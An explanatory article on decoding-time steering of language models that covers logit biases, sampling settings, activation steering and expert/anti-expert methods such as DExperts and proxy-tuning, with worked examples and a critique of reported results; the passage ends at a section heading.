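# Decoding-time steering of language model outputs and how to measure it

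## How a model picks the next token, and where steering can enter

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. A formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software running the model draws the next token from them. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "decoding" for the procedures that turn these probabilities into text. Decoding-time steering means intervening in that process to change which tokens come out, without changing the prompt or the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Researchers have used it to make text less toxic, more cheerful or more formal, to keep it on a topic, and to bring it closer to what people say they prefer.

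### One step of generation

Suppose the text so far is "My neighbour is" and, to keep the arithmetic small, the vocabulary has only four tokens: "kind", "loud", "strange" and "stupid". (Real vocabularies run to tens of thousands.) The model takes in the whole context, meaning the prompt plus everything generated so far, and returns four logits, say 3, 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

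p(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the logit of token i. The resulting probabilities are 64.4% for "kind", 23.7% for "loud", 8.7% for "strange" and 3.2% for "stupid". They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all four would change nothing. Adding a number to just one logit, called a logit bias, multiplies that token's odds.

Most systems adjust the distribution before drawing from it. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, "kind" rises to 86.5% and "stupid" falls to 0.2%; at 2, they are 45.5% and 10.2%. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) explains that as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and that as the temperature grows, all tokens become equally likely. Greedy decoding can make a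 model repeat itself. Sampling from the full distribution avoids that but sometimes picks very improbable tokens that make the text incoherent.

Truncation is the usual compromise. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, so k = 2 leaves "kind" at 73.1% and "loud" at 26.9%. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. With p = 0.9, it keeps three tokens, because the top two total only 88.1%. Wang and colleagues explain that no single k suits every context. A fixed k discards good tokens when many continuations are reasonable and keeps nonsensical ones when only one or two are. Top-p varies the number of tokens it keeps according to the shape of the distribution.

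Both rules keep or drop tokens based on their probability, regardless of values. "Stupid" drops out of the example because it is improbable, and both rules would keep this insult in a context where it was the most probable word. Still, both settings affect how often insults appear, which complicates measuring the effect of anything else.

The software then draws a token, appends it to the context and runs the model again, until the model produces an end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities at each step. Small per-step chances therefore add up, and a token with a 3.2% chance at each of twenty steps would appear at least once in about 48% of outputs. An early token also changes the context for every later one, so steering a single step can change the rest of the text.

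### Models and measures

A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token of a large body of text. A tuned model is a base model that has been trained further on instructions or preferences. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", a base model may continue with more quiz questions, while a tuned model will normally answer. In papers on steering, "base model" can also mean the model being steered, whether or not it has been tuned.

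A reward model scores how good a finished output is. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a reward model on pairs of replies in which a person had marked the better reply. They used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the gap between two rewards determines the chance that a person prefers one reply to the other. Under this formula, a person should prefer a reply with reward 2 to one with reward 1 about 73% of the time. Steering often needs a judgement before the output is finished, so researchers train a reward predictor, usually called a value function, to estimate the complete output's reward from the text so far.

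KL divergence measures how far the steered distribution q has moved from the unsteered distribution p:

KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ q(i) ln( q(i) / p(i) )

With the natural logarithm, the divergence is measured in nats. Banning "stupid" in the example and rescaling the other three tokens gives a divergence of only 0.03 nats, since the ban removes little probability. Forcing "loud" every time gives 1.44 nats. Swapping p and q would make the divergence for the ban infinite, because the steered distribution gives zero probability to a token that the unsteered one allows. The divergence over a whole output is the sum of the expected per-step divergences. Mudgal and colleagues treat this total as a rough proxy for damage to the model's other abilities. They limit their comparisons to totals below 10 nats because they expect the model to overfit the reward beyond that.

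Perplexity measures how poorly a given model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a text has a perplexity of 4 if every token had a probability of one in four. Steering papers commonly use perplexity under a separate model as a measure of fluency, which calls for some caution. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) had a model complete Shakespeare's couplets and scored the results with an early GPT model. The unsteered completions averaged 44, the steered ones 71, and Shakespeare's own lines 334. Low perplexity means that the text is predictable to the scoring model, so good writing in an unfamiliar style scores poorly.

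### Four places to intervene

To get different outputs from a model, one can change the prompt, the weights, or the computation during generation, or generate several complete outputs and choose among them. Changes to the computation can modify either the logits or the hidden states, which are the intermediate numbers that the model passes between its layers before it computes the logits.

| What changes | Example | Least access needed | Decoding-time steering? |
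|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Add "Be polite" | Text only | No |
| Weights | Train further on polite replies | Weights | No |
| Logits or probabilities | Lower the logit of "stupid" at each step | Logits, or an interface that applies the change | Yes |
| Hidden states | Add a "politeness" vector to one layer at each step | Weights | Yes |
| Choice of finished output | Draw ten replies, keep the politest | Text only | No |

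The last column follows from the definition above, but usage varies. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, sort methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding, and count hidden-state edits as acting during decoding. Wang and colleagues list such edits separately from decoding algorithms. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) classes both changes to logits and best-of-n, in which a reward model picks the best of n finished outputs, as decoding-time alignment. This grouping is partly reasonable because a program can also choose among short blocks of text during generation, and *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this becomes best-of-n once a block is as long as the output.

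Steering and prompting are less distinct than the table suggests, because a prompt also works by changing token probabilities. *PREADD* (2023) writes the effect of an added instruction as the log-probability of each next token with the instruction minus its log-probability without it. Adding that difference to the original log-probabilities gives back the prompted model. Multiplying the difference by 2 or −1 before adding it gives a result that no prompt was written to produce. The multiplier then acts as a steering strength, the constant that sets how large an intervention is. The four places therefore differ in what a person has to modify, though the resulting shift in probabilities may look much the same.

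How a person can steer a model depends on their access to it. Someone with access only to text can only change the prompt or choose among finished outputs, unless the provider offers other controls. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes one that doesn't require the caller to see any logits. The caller lists tokens, each with a bias between −100 and 100, and the server adds each bias to the token's logit before sampling. Values between −1 and 1 make a token slightly more or less likely, while values near −100 should ban it and values near 100 should force it.

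The same interface can return log-probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. This is a small set for methods that re-score candidates. Yang and Klein, for instance, considered the top 200 at every step. Full logits allow any reweighting of the vocabulary, though a method that adds a second model usually needs that model to divide text into the same tokens. Editing hidden states or training the model requires the weights, or a provider willing to do it for the user.

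Providers have been restricting access to token probabilities and sampling settings. Welleck and colleagues observed in 2024 that commercial interfaces increasingly withheld next-token distributions, partly for security. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, as it stood in August 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. OpenAI cautions that support for its parameters varies, particularly among newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, users quote an error message stating that log-probabilities are not available for reasoning models in the GPT-5 series, although GPT-5.1 did return some. The companies that run closed models therefore largely control token-level steering of them, and outside researchers mostly have to work with models whose weights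 they can download.

### From PPLM to reward-guided decoding

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) cites work from 2017 and 2018 on "weighted decoding", which adds an outside score to each candidate token, along with a complaint that it often made the text less fluent. The paper's own method, PPLM, changes the network's stored hidden states instead. At every step, a small classifier computes which way to push them to make the text, for example, more positive or more about science, and a strength of zero gives back the original model. PPLM worked on a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, but slowly. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) returned to adjusting token probabilities. It runs a small language model twice, once conditioned on the wanted attribute and once on its opposite, and uses Bayes' rule to work out how strongly each candidate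 token points to the wanted one. On a larger GPT-2, GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 3.116 for PPLM and 0.060 without steering. FUDGE (2021) uses a predictor that estimates from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the attribute, so it can steer a line of poetry towards its rhyme several syllables early. From 2023 the steering signal was increasingly a reward. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) adds a scaled reward to the logits of the top candidates, and Mudgal and colleagues derived a similar rule from the theory of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn more reward. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) lists several successors, including methods that search ahead and one that imitates different amounts of preference training without retraining. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues,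 2026) replaces reweighting with a filter that blocks any token after which the predicted chance of a safe output falls below a threshold, and leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged.

### Two questions about any result

If a steered model insults people less often than it did before, several things besides steering could explain the change. A lower temperature or a tighter top-p also removes improbable words, and an added instruction acts on the same probabilities. If the comparison is between a steered tuned model and an unsteered base model, training could account for most of the difference. A good output under steering might also have been good without it. Einbinder and colleagues call an intervention unnecessary when it alters an output that would have been safe anyway, and they object that earlier methods set no limit on how often this happens.

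The criterion rate is the share of sampled outputs that meet a value criterion, which is a stated test such as "contains no insult". A classifier, language model or person acts as the scorer and applies the test. A higher average reward does not show that more outputs meet the criterion, because the average can also rise when acceptable outputs improve and bad ones remain just as common. The result also depends on whether one counts individual outputs or prompts. Deng and Raffel sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and reported the probability that at least one was toxic. If each continuation independently had a 2% chance of being toxic, that probability would be about 40%.

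## A fixed bias on token scores or hidden states

The simplest way to steer a model during generation is to pick a token and add the same number b to its logit at every step. If the token had probability p, the softmax formula now gives it

p′ = p·eᵇ / (1 − p + p·eᵇ)

Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ cancels the denominator:

p′ / (1 − p′) = eᵇ · p / (1 − p)

The bias therefore multiplies the token's odds by eᵇ, regardless of the other logits. The probabilities of the remaining tokens all shrink by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same.

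### How far a given bias goes

If four tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, adding 2 to the logit of the last multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.39, which raises it from 0.05 to 0.369. Dividing the four weights by their new total, 1.319, gives probabilities of 0.379, 0.227, 0.114 and 0.280. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is b·p′ − ln(1 − p + p·eᵇ), where b is the bias and p and p′ are the last token's probabilities before and after the change. Here it is 0.56 − 0.28, or about 0.28 nats.

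The same bias hardly helps a token that starts at 0.01%, raising it only to 0.07%. Getting that token to 28% would take a bias of about 8.3, which would make the token that started at 5% almost certain.

| Probability before | Bias −2 | Bias +2 | Bias +5 | Bias +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.07% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1% | 0.14% | 6.9% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 28% | 89% | 99.9% |
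| 50% | 12% | 88% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Under greedy decoding, a bias has an effect only if it changes which token scores highest. In the four-token example, a bias of 2 on the fourth token still leaves the first token with the highest score, but with any bias above ln(0.50/0.05), or about 2.3, the fourth token is chosen every time.

Modest changes add up over a longer text. If each of 20 steps independently offered the token a 5% chance, it would appear at least once in 64% of outputs. At 28% per step, it would appear in 99.9% of them, and on average 5.6 times instead of once. The divergence would reach 5.7 nats after 20 steps, and after 36 it would pass the 10-nat limit that Mudgal and colleagues used. Pushing a rare token down adds much less divergence. A bias of −2 cuts the 5% chance to 0.7%, and the chance of at least one appearance in 20 steps to 13%, while adding about 0.03 nats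 per step. Real steps aren't independent, because a word that has just appeared changes the odds of its appearing again.

### Tokens, words and meanings

People who use a logit bias usually want to target a word, but a word can correspond to several tokens. In a help page updated in December 2026, OpenAI shows how to discourage the word "time" with two entries, because "time" with a leading space and "time" without one are different tokens. The model can still write "Time" or assemble the word from smaller tokens. Some words have no token of their own, so the user can bias only a fragment, which also changes the odds of other words containing it. Token IDs also differ between models, so a list made for one model may be wrong for another.

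Synonyms are harder to deal with. OpenAI notes that a model banned from using "pot" in a sentence about making soup may write "saucepan" instead. Such substitutions matter more when the aim is to reduce insults. Suppose that at some step "stupid" has a 20% chance, "dumb" has 10%, and harmless words share the rest. Banning "stupid" spreads its 20% over the other tokens in proportion, so "dumb" rises to 12.5%. The chance of an insult falls from 30% to 12.5%, but counting only "stupid" would show a fall from 20% to zero and overstate the effect.

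A fixed bias also applies regardless of context. A negative bias lowers the score of "stupid" as much in "there are no stupid questions" as in an insult, and a positive bias favours a word even where it makes no sense. OpenAI's example of a positive bias adds 5 to the score of "microwave", which multiplies the word's odds by 148. OpenAI suggests a smaller value if the model starts repeating the word.

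### Where a logit bias is available

According to the December 2026 help page, OpenAI's API accepts a logit bias only on supported Chat Completions models. Chat Completions is the older of OpenAI's two main interfaces for text generation. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* recommends the newer one, Responses, for all new projects, and a 2025 version of OpenAI's Ruby library has no logit bias among the Responses parameters. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have further limits. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning, and they can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. That list of settings doesn't include logit bias, so a developer would have to test it on the specific model.

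Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. In July 2025, it listed logit bias among the parameters that reasoning models didn't support. As of May 2026, its API reference still included the parameter, with the same range as OpenAI's.

People who run open-weight models themselves have more choice. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running models, and its *Sampling Parameters* documentation lists a logit bias, a set of allowed tokens, a list of banned words and a slot for the user's own function on the logits. The vLLM code applies the logit bias by adding its values to the logits. According to NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*, vLLM loads custom functions when the engine starts, and a request can switch them on or pass them settings but can't bring new code. Someone who rents a model from a provider that runs vLLM may therefore be able to use the fixed bias but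 not their own function.

### Choosing the tokens from data

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-picked word with statistics from labelled text. Its method, SWAI, scores every token by how typical it is of text with the desired property, then applies a moderate bias to many tokens at once. It needs no training and no second model.

The first stage is counting. For politeness, the labelled text is a set of requests that people had rated as polite, neutral or impolite. Let a be the number of times a token appears in the polite requests, out of A tokens in total, and let r and R be the same counts for the other requests. Both a and r include a small smoothing term (1% of the token's overall count, and at least 0.01), which keeps zeros from breaking the formula. The score is the difference between two log-odds:

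s = ln( a / (A − a) ) − ln( r / (R − r) )

It is positive for tokens that are more common in polite text. SWAI then divides s by its approximate standard error to get a z-score:

z = s / √(1/a + 1/r)

Suppose a token appears 40 times in 10,000 tokens of polite text and 10 times in 10,000 tokens of the other text. Ignoring smoothing, s is 1.39 and the division gives a z of 3.9. A token that appears 4 times in the polite text and once in the other has almost the same s, but its z is only 1.2. The z-score measures how confident we can be that a token is more common in the target text, so a common word slightly associated with the target can outrank a rare word strongly associated with it. In the toxicity table, for example, "you" ranks above every swear word.

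During generation, SWAI takes the model's 100 most probable tokens at each step, ranks them by z-score, and adds 1.5 to the logits of the top half. Considering only 100 candidates keeps it from promoting a typical word that makes no sense in the sentence. It also makes the method a little sensitive to context, since a token can be in the favoured half at one step and not at the next. The boost multiplies the odds of drawing a token from the favoured half by e^1.5, or 4.5. If that half held 50% of the probability before the boost, it holds 82% afterwards, a KL divergence of 0.22 nats from the original distribution. About 46 such steps would add up to more than 10 nats, so SWAI can move a long text quite far from what the model would have written. An and colleagues report perplexity but no KL divergence.

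Counting tokens instead of words partly solves the spelling problem. Three forms of "why" are among the four most typical tokens of impolite requests, each with its own score. Synonyms also get scores if they occur in the labelled text. But a token still has the same score however it is used, and the scores reflect any other differences between the two sets of texts. "Her", "black" and "women" are among the 50 most typical tokens of toxic text. With only two classes, a token's non-toxic score is its toxic score with the sign reversed, so someone using this table to reduce toxicity would tend to steer the model away from those words too.

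#### Results on reading level and politeness

An and colleagues had two Llama models, with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters, rewrite news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced level and rewrite requests as polite, neutral or impolite. GPT-4o classified each output, and the figures below are the shares it placed in the intended class. GeDi is the method of Krause and colleagues, and DExperts steers with two additional fine-tuned models.

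| Method | Reading level, 8B | Reading level, 1B | Politeness, 8B | Politeness, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 28.9% | 56.7% | 49.5% |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 37.7% | 22.1% | 15.6% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 15.6% | 68.8% | 71.4% |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 71.1% | 77.2% | 79.2% |

SWAI beats prompting by a large margin, but both models were base models, which may treat "Write at an elementary level" as text to continue rather than an instruction. Prompting scored close to the 33% expected from guessing on reading level, about what a model that doesn't follow instructions would score. The experiment therefore doesn't show that SWAI beats prompting a tuned model, which is the choice most users face. The reading-level scores for DExperts are also hard to use because its kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is exactly zero for both models. This and its other scores are consistent with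 a test in which either every target or every judged label was the same level.

There is better evidence that the table itself produces the effect. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens and kept everything else the same, accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points on reading level and 25 to 36 on politeness. Using the advanced-text table when the target was elementary text cut accuracy on that class from 91.7% to 9.5%. These tests also help address the possibility that the judge picked up on length, which might have happened because the experiment capped outputs at 650, 800 and 1,000 tokens for the three reading levels. The caps stayed in place when the scores were shuffled.

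A second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, put 85.2% of the reading-level outputs in the intended class. Accuracies from three human annotators were lower, at 78% for elementary, 63% for intermediate and 73% for advanced texts. None of the reported measures tests whether a rewritten article kept its meaning.

An and colleagues also varied the size of the bias on the reading-level task with the larger model. Accuracy was 64.7% at a bias of 1.0, peaked at 84.5% at 1.5, and fell at 2.0 and 2.5. They attribute the fall to the bias overriding the model's use of context, which made the text less coherent and its reading level harder to recognise. Four values on one task are too few to recommend 1.5 in general. The headline result is also this peak, so it benefits from having been picked as the best of the four settings.

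#### The toxicity test

In the toxicity experiment, An and colleagues steered the model towards toxic text rather than away from it, and measured how often its output was toxic. With prompting alone, the judge rated only 0.5% of the continuations meant to be toxic as toxic, which the researchers treat as a failure of control. SWAI raised this share, the recall, to 38.5%. DExperts reached 58.3% and had a slightly higher F1 score, which combines recall with precision (0.585 against 0.552). SWAI was more precise, since 97.6% of its outputs judged toxic were meant to be, compared with 72.2% for DExperts.

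None of this measures how well SWAI makes a model less toxic. SWAI's stated purpose is to reduce harm, and a table that can push towards toxic words should be able to push away from them. But text can be toxic without containing any of the listed words, and the experiment doesn't measure how often that happens when the list is used for prevention.

### The same bias, one step earlier

Just before it produces logits, a language model has a final hidden state h, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. It multiplies h by an output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and may add a constant vector c. Steering can enter here by adding a vector v to h. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, work with exactly this set-up, and multiplying out gives

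W(h + v) + c = (Wh + c) + Wv

The first term on the right is the original logits. The second, Wv, doesn't depend on h, so adding a fixed v at this point is exactly equivalent to adding a fixed bias to the logits. Each token's bias is the dot product of v with that token's row of W. Many models rescale the hidden state shortly before multiplying it by W, and the equivalence holds only if v is added after the rescaling.

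Most sets of token biases have no matching v, because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and v has far fewer numbers. In particular, adding v usually can't raise one token's score alone, because the scores of tokens with similar rows in W rise too. This may help when those tokens are synonyms, but words the user doesn't want to affect can also have similar rows.

If v is added at an earlier layer, the remaining layers process it together with the rest of the hidden state. Those layers are nonlinear, so the same vector can change the logits differently after different prompts. Later tokens also draw on the altered states of earlier ones. A hidden-state vector's effect can therefore adapt to context, unlike that of a fixed logit bias, but it cannot be predicted from W alone.

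### Contrastive activation addition

The usual way to find a vector for an earlier layer is to compare examples, a method An and colleagues trace to two papers. In 2023, Turner and colleagues took the difference between the hidden states, or activations, that a model produces for two opposing prompts. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues averaged such differences over many pairs to get a more stable direction, and called this contrastive activation addition.

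To make a model more polite, one would write many pairs of texts that differ mainly in politeness, run the model on all of them, and record the hidden state at a chosen layer. The steering vector is the mean for the polite texts minus the mean for the rude ones. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, give the version they use as a baseline:

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the two means, and dividing their difference by its length gives v unit length. During generation, the program adds αv to the hidden state at that layer for each new token, where α is the steering strength. Averaging should cancel differences that vary at random between pairs, such as topic, but not systematic ones, so if the polite texts are also longer, v will partly encode text length.

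Using a single vector relies on politeness having roughly the same direction everywhere. Raval and colleagues cite studies that cast doubt on this. In those studies, the effect of steering varied widely between inputs, some interventions had the opposite of the intended effect, and for many behaviours the differences between pairs pointed in scattered directions. Scattered differences have a short mean, but scaling that mean to unit length hides how scattered they were. An average effect in the intended direction can therefore hide prompts on which the vector has the opposite effect.

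Their explanation is that hidden states lie on curved surfaces, so a straight push moves a state away from those the model normally produces. They estimated distances along the surface for four concepts, including power-seeking, and found that these often differed substantially from straight-line distances. Their alternative, which moves the state along a curve fitted to the examples, generally did better than a straight push on two small tuned models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. However, the procedure is more complicated, and the curve depends on the examples as much as the vector did.

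### Searching for a vector under a KL penalty

One can also use a reward to search for v, instead of taking it from contrasting texts, either once for all prompts or separately for each. Entesari and colleagues' method, MISVO, searches separately for each prompt. It adds a different vector, uₜ, just before the output matrix at each position t in the output. By the identity above, each uₜ is a logit bias for that position, and it stays the same whatever text has come before. That makes sense only because the search is for one prompt at a time.

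All the vectors start at zero. In each round, the program samples a batch of complete responses and scores them with a reward model or another automatic test. It compares each response's score with the average of the others, then shifts the vectors to make the tokens of better responses more likely and those of worse ones less likely. A penalty pulls the steered model back towards the unsteered one. After the last round, the program returns the highest-scoring response from any round.

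The penalty is the main new idea. One could penalise the length of uₜ, but two vectors of equal length can have very different effects on the probabilities. Penalising the KL divergence of the whole output directly is difficult, because steering one token changes which contexts come later, and estimates of that effect are noisy. Entesari and colleagues use an approximation for small changes:

KL ≈ ½ · Var(Wuₜ)

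The variance is taken over the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the unsteered probabilities. A vector that raises every logit equally has zero variance, so the approximation correctly gives zero divergence. Biasing a single token by b gives ½·b²·p(1 − p), which can be checked against the earlier example. For a token at 5% and a bias of 0.2, the approximation gives 0.00095 nats and the true figure is 0.00107. For a bias of 2, it gives 0.095, a third of the true 0.28. The paper proves that the gradient of its penalty matches that of the full divergence for small interventions and states that this gives no guarantee for large ones.

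The experiments compared MISVO with best-of-n and with AISP, an earlier search method that also adds vectors just before the output matrix. Each method could draw the same number of responses per prompt, either 256 or 1,024 depending on the model. On 500 questions from a human preference dataset, MISVO found responses with a higher average reward than best-of-n on all four models, for instance 9.29 against 8.70 on the smallest. AISP did better than MISVO only on Llama-3-8B, with 11.07 against 10.80. On 120 programming problems, where the reward was the share of unit tests passed, MISVO scored 73.9% against 70.3% for best-of-n on the smallest model and 76.1% against 73.9% on the next. On Llama-3-8B the two tied at 73.3%. The paper includes this tie in the six of seven comparisons where it reports that MISVO had the highest average.

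A smaller test, on 100 prompts and the smallest model, measured how much each form of steering changed the model's token predictions. It summed the per-token divergence over responses written by the unsteered model, so it left out the way steering changes the context for later tokens.

| Method | Average best reward | KL divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n (256 responses) | 8.89 | not measured |
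| Steering, penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| Steering, direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 120 |
| Steering, no penalty | 9.31 | 162 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 304 |
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |

MISVO had the highest reward and moved the model much less than steering without a penalty did. At 47.5 nats, the shift is still far beyond the range to which Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons, and far outside the region where MISVO's approximation is accurate, so the method is "minimally invasive" only compared with the alternatives. The rewards also varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of about 3. A differently tuned penalty on vector length might have done better than the one tested.

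The score that guided each search also measured its result. On the preference questions, part of the gain may come from text that scores higher on this reward model without being better. On the programming problems, the search needed the unit tests to find its best answer, so a user without such tests could not expect the same pass rate.

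## A bias taken from the difference between two models

A fixed list that penalises "her" because the word is common in toxic text penalises it in every sentence. Running two more language models alongside the main one makes the bias depend on context. The expert has had extra training on text with the desired trait, and the anti-expert on text without it. At every step, both receive the same text as the main model, and the bias is the expert's logits minus the anti-expert's.

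*DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". A model trained on toxic comments scores "her" higher than "his" as the next word, though neither word is toxic. The paper's method, DExperts, lowers the score of "her" here and can leave it unchanged in the next sentence.

### The formula and an example

Let z, z⁺ and z⁻ be the logits from the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, and let α be the steering strength. The steered logits are

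z̃ = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

The softmax turns sums of logits into products of probabilities, so the same rule is

p̃(i) ∝ p(i) · ( p⁺(i) / p⁻(i) )^α

Suppose the main model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The anti-expert gives them 2/3 and 1/3, and the expert gives them 1/3 and 2/3, so the expert-to-anti-expert ratios are 0.5 and 2. At a strength of 2, the weights become 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.15 and 0.4 × 2² = 1.6, and the second token's probability rises from 40% to 91%. At a strength of 1, it would rise to 73%.

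The ratios are least reliable for very rare tokens, where both probabilities are tiny. If the example included a nonsensical third token, with a probability of 0.001% under the main model, 0.02% under the expert and 0.0001% under the anti-expert, its ratio would be 200. A strength of 2 would turn that into 40,000, and the software would draw the token about 19% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore apply top-k or top-p to the main model's distribution first, set the logits of all discarded tokens to minus infinity, and only then add the bias. But a good token discarded in the first step can't be chosen, however much the expert favours it.

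Subtraction also cancels whatever the two models share. Both were trained on comments from the same source so that the bias would reflect toxicity rather than the general style of online comments.

### How GeDi differs

GeDi, the method of Krause and colleagues, also compares two predictions, but it turns them into a probability that the text belongs to the wanted class c:

p̃(i) ∝ p(i) · P(c | text so far, i)^ω

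Here ω is the steering strength. If both classes are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives P = Rρ / (1 + Rρ), where ρ is the token's own ratio, as in DExperts, and R is the same ratio for all the text so far. Since P can't exceed 1, the push fades once the text clearly belongs to the wanted class. With ω = 2 and neutral text so far (R = 1), the second token in the example rises from 40% to 73%. If the text already points to the wanted class by ten to one, it rises only to 47%. DExperts would give 91% both times. (GeDi in practice also scales the evidence by the length of the text, which I leave out of these figures.)

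GeDi adds a filter that drops the candidates with the lowest class probability, which makes the steering more aggressive. GeDi's comparison also cancels shared traits. Krause and colleagues trained their small model on film reviews. When used alone, it tended to turn any prompt into a film review, but as a guide it could make text on other subjects more positive.

### DExperts on GPT-2

Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, at a strength of 2. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They then sampled 25 continuations, each up to 20 tokens long, for each of 10,000 nontoxic prompts. Toxicity probability below is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that an automatic classifier labeled toxic.

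| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.094 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 40.6 | not reported |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.248 |
| DExperts, small pair | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.186 |
| DExperts, large pair | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.334 |

The expert alone was hardly less toxic than GPT-2, so most of the improvement came from the contrast with the anti-expert. A pair of 124-million-parameter models worked about as well as a pair the size of GPT-2 Large, though the text was less predictable. Generation took about 3.6 times as long with the large pair as without steering. The comparison with GeDi is less informative about the two formulas, because GeDi ran with its own filter, repetition penalty and recommended settings.

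Human raters saw a smaller difference. On 120 prompts, they picked the DExperts text as less toxic 10% more often than the unsteered text, and rated the two equally fluent. One likely reason is that they compared single continuations. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, the fall from 0.520 to 0.128 would mean that this chance fell from 2.9% to 0.5%, so most pairs would contain no toxic text.

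The experiments on sentiment show that it helps to have both models, because pushing a model away from one trait doesn't necessarily move it towards the opposite one. For prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25, the full method made 36% of continuations positive, compared with 4% when only a negative anti-expert was used.

These results come from a 2019 model, and later tests are mixed. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the toxicity experiment on GPT-2 and found that toxic outputs fell from 4.2% to zero, but that generation was slower, which it describes as a significant barrier for chatbots. *UniDetox* (2025), which proposes a competing method, found that DExperts did poorly on OPT-6.7B and better on Falcon-7B and Llama 2 7B. *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Tong, Zemour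 and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to social bias, using small biased and anti-biased models, and reported less gender, race and religious bias on several measures, with language performance preserved.

### Proxy-tuning

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used a small tuned model as the expert and the same model before tuning as the anti-expert, instead of models of good and bad text. The difference between their outputs approximates what tuning would do to a larger model. It also acts as a reward for each token, which links the method to preference training. The researchers steered the base versions of Llama 2 13B and 70B with the 7B chat model and the 7B base model, at a strength of 1.

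The formula can also be regrouped as z⁺ + (z − z⁻), which starts from the small tuned model and adds the difference between a large and a small base model. Contrastive decoding is based on that difference. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as comparing a preferred model's logits with a reference model's and lowering the scores of tokens that the reference favours. The reference can be the same model with a different prompt, as in PREADD.

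The results for the 70B model are below. ToxiGen measures how often a model continues a list of hateful statements with more toxic text, so lower is better. In AlpacaFarm, a judge compares answers to open-ended instructions. GSM contains arithmetic word problems, and TruthfulQA contains misleading questions.

| Test | 70B base | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
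| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM, accuracy | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen, % toxic | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

"Gap closed" is the improvement from steering divided by the improvement from direct tuning:

gap closed = (steered − base) / (directly tuned − base)

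Liu and colleagues report an average of 88% for the 70B model, though the rounded scores in the table give 87%.

#### Which tokens changed

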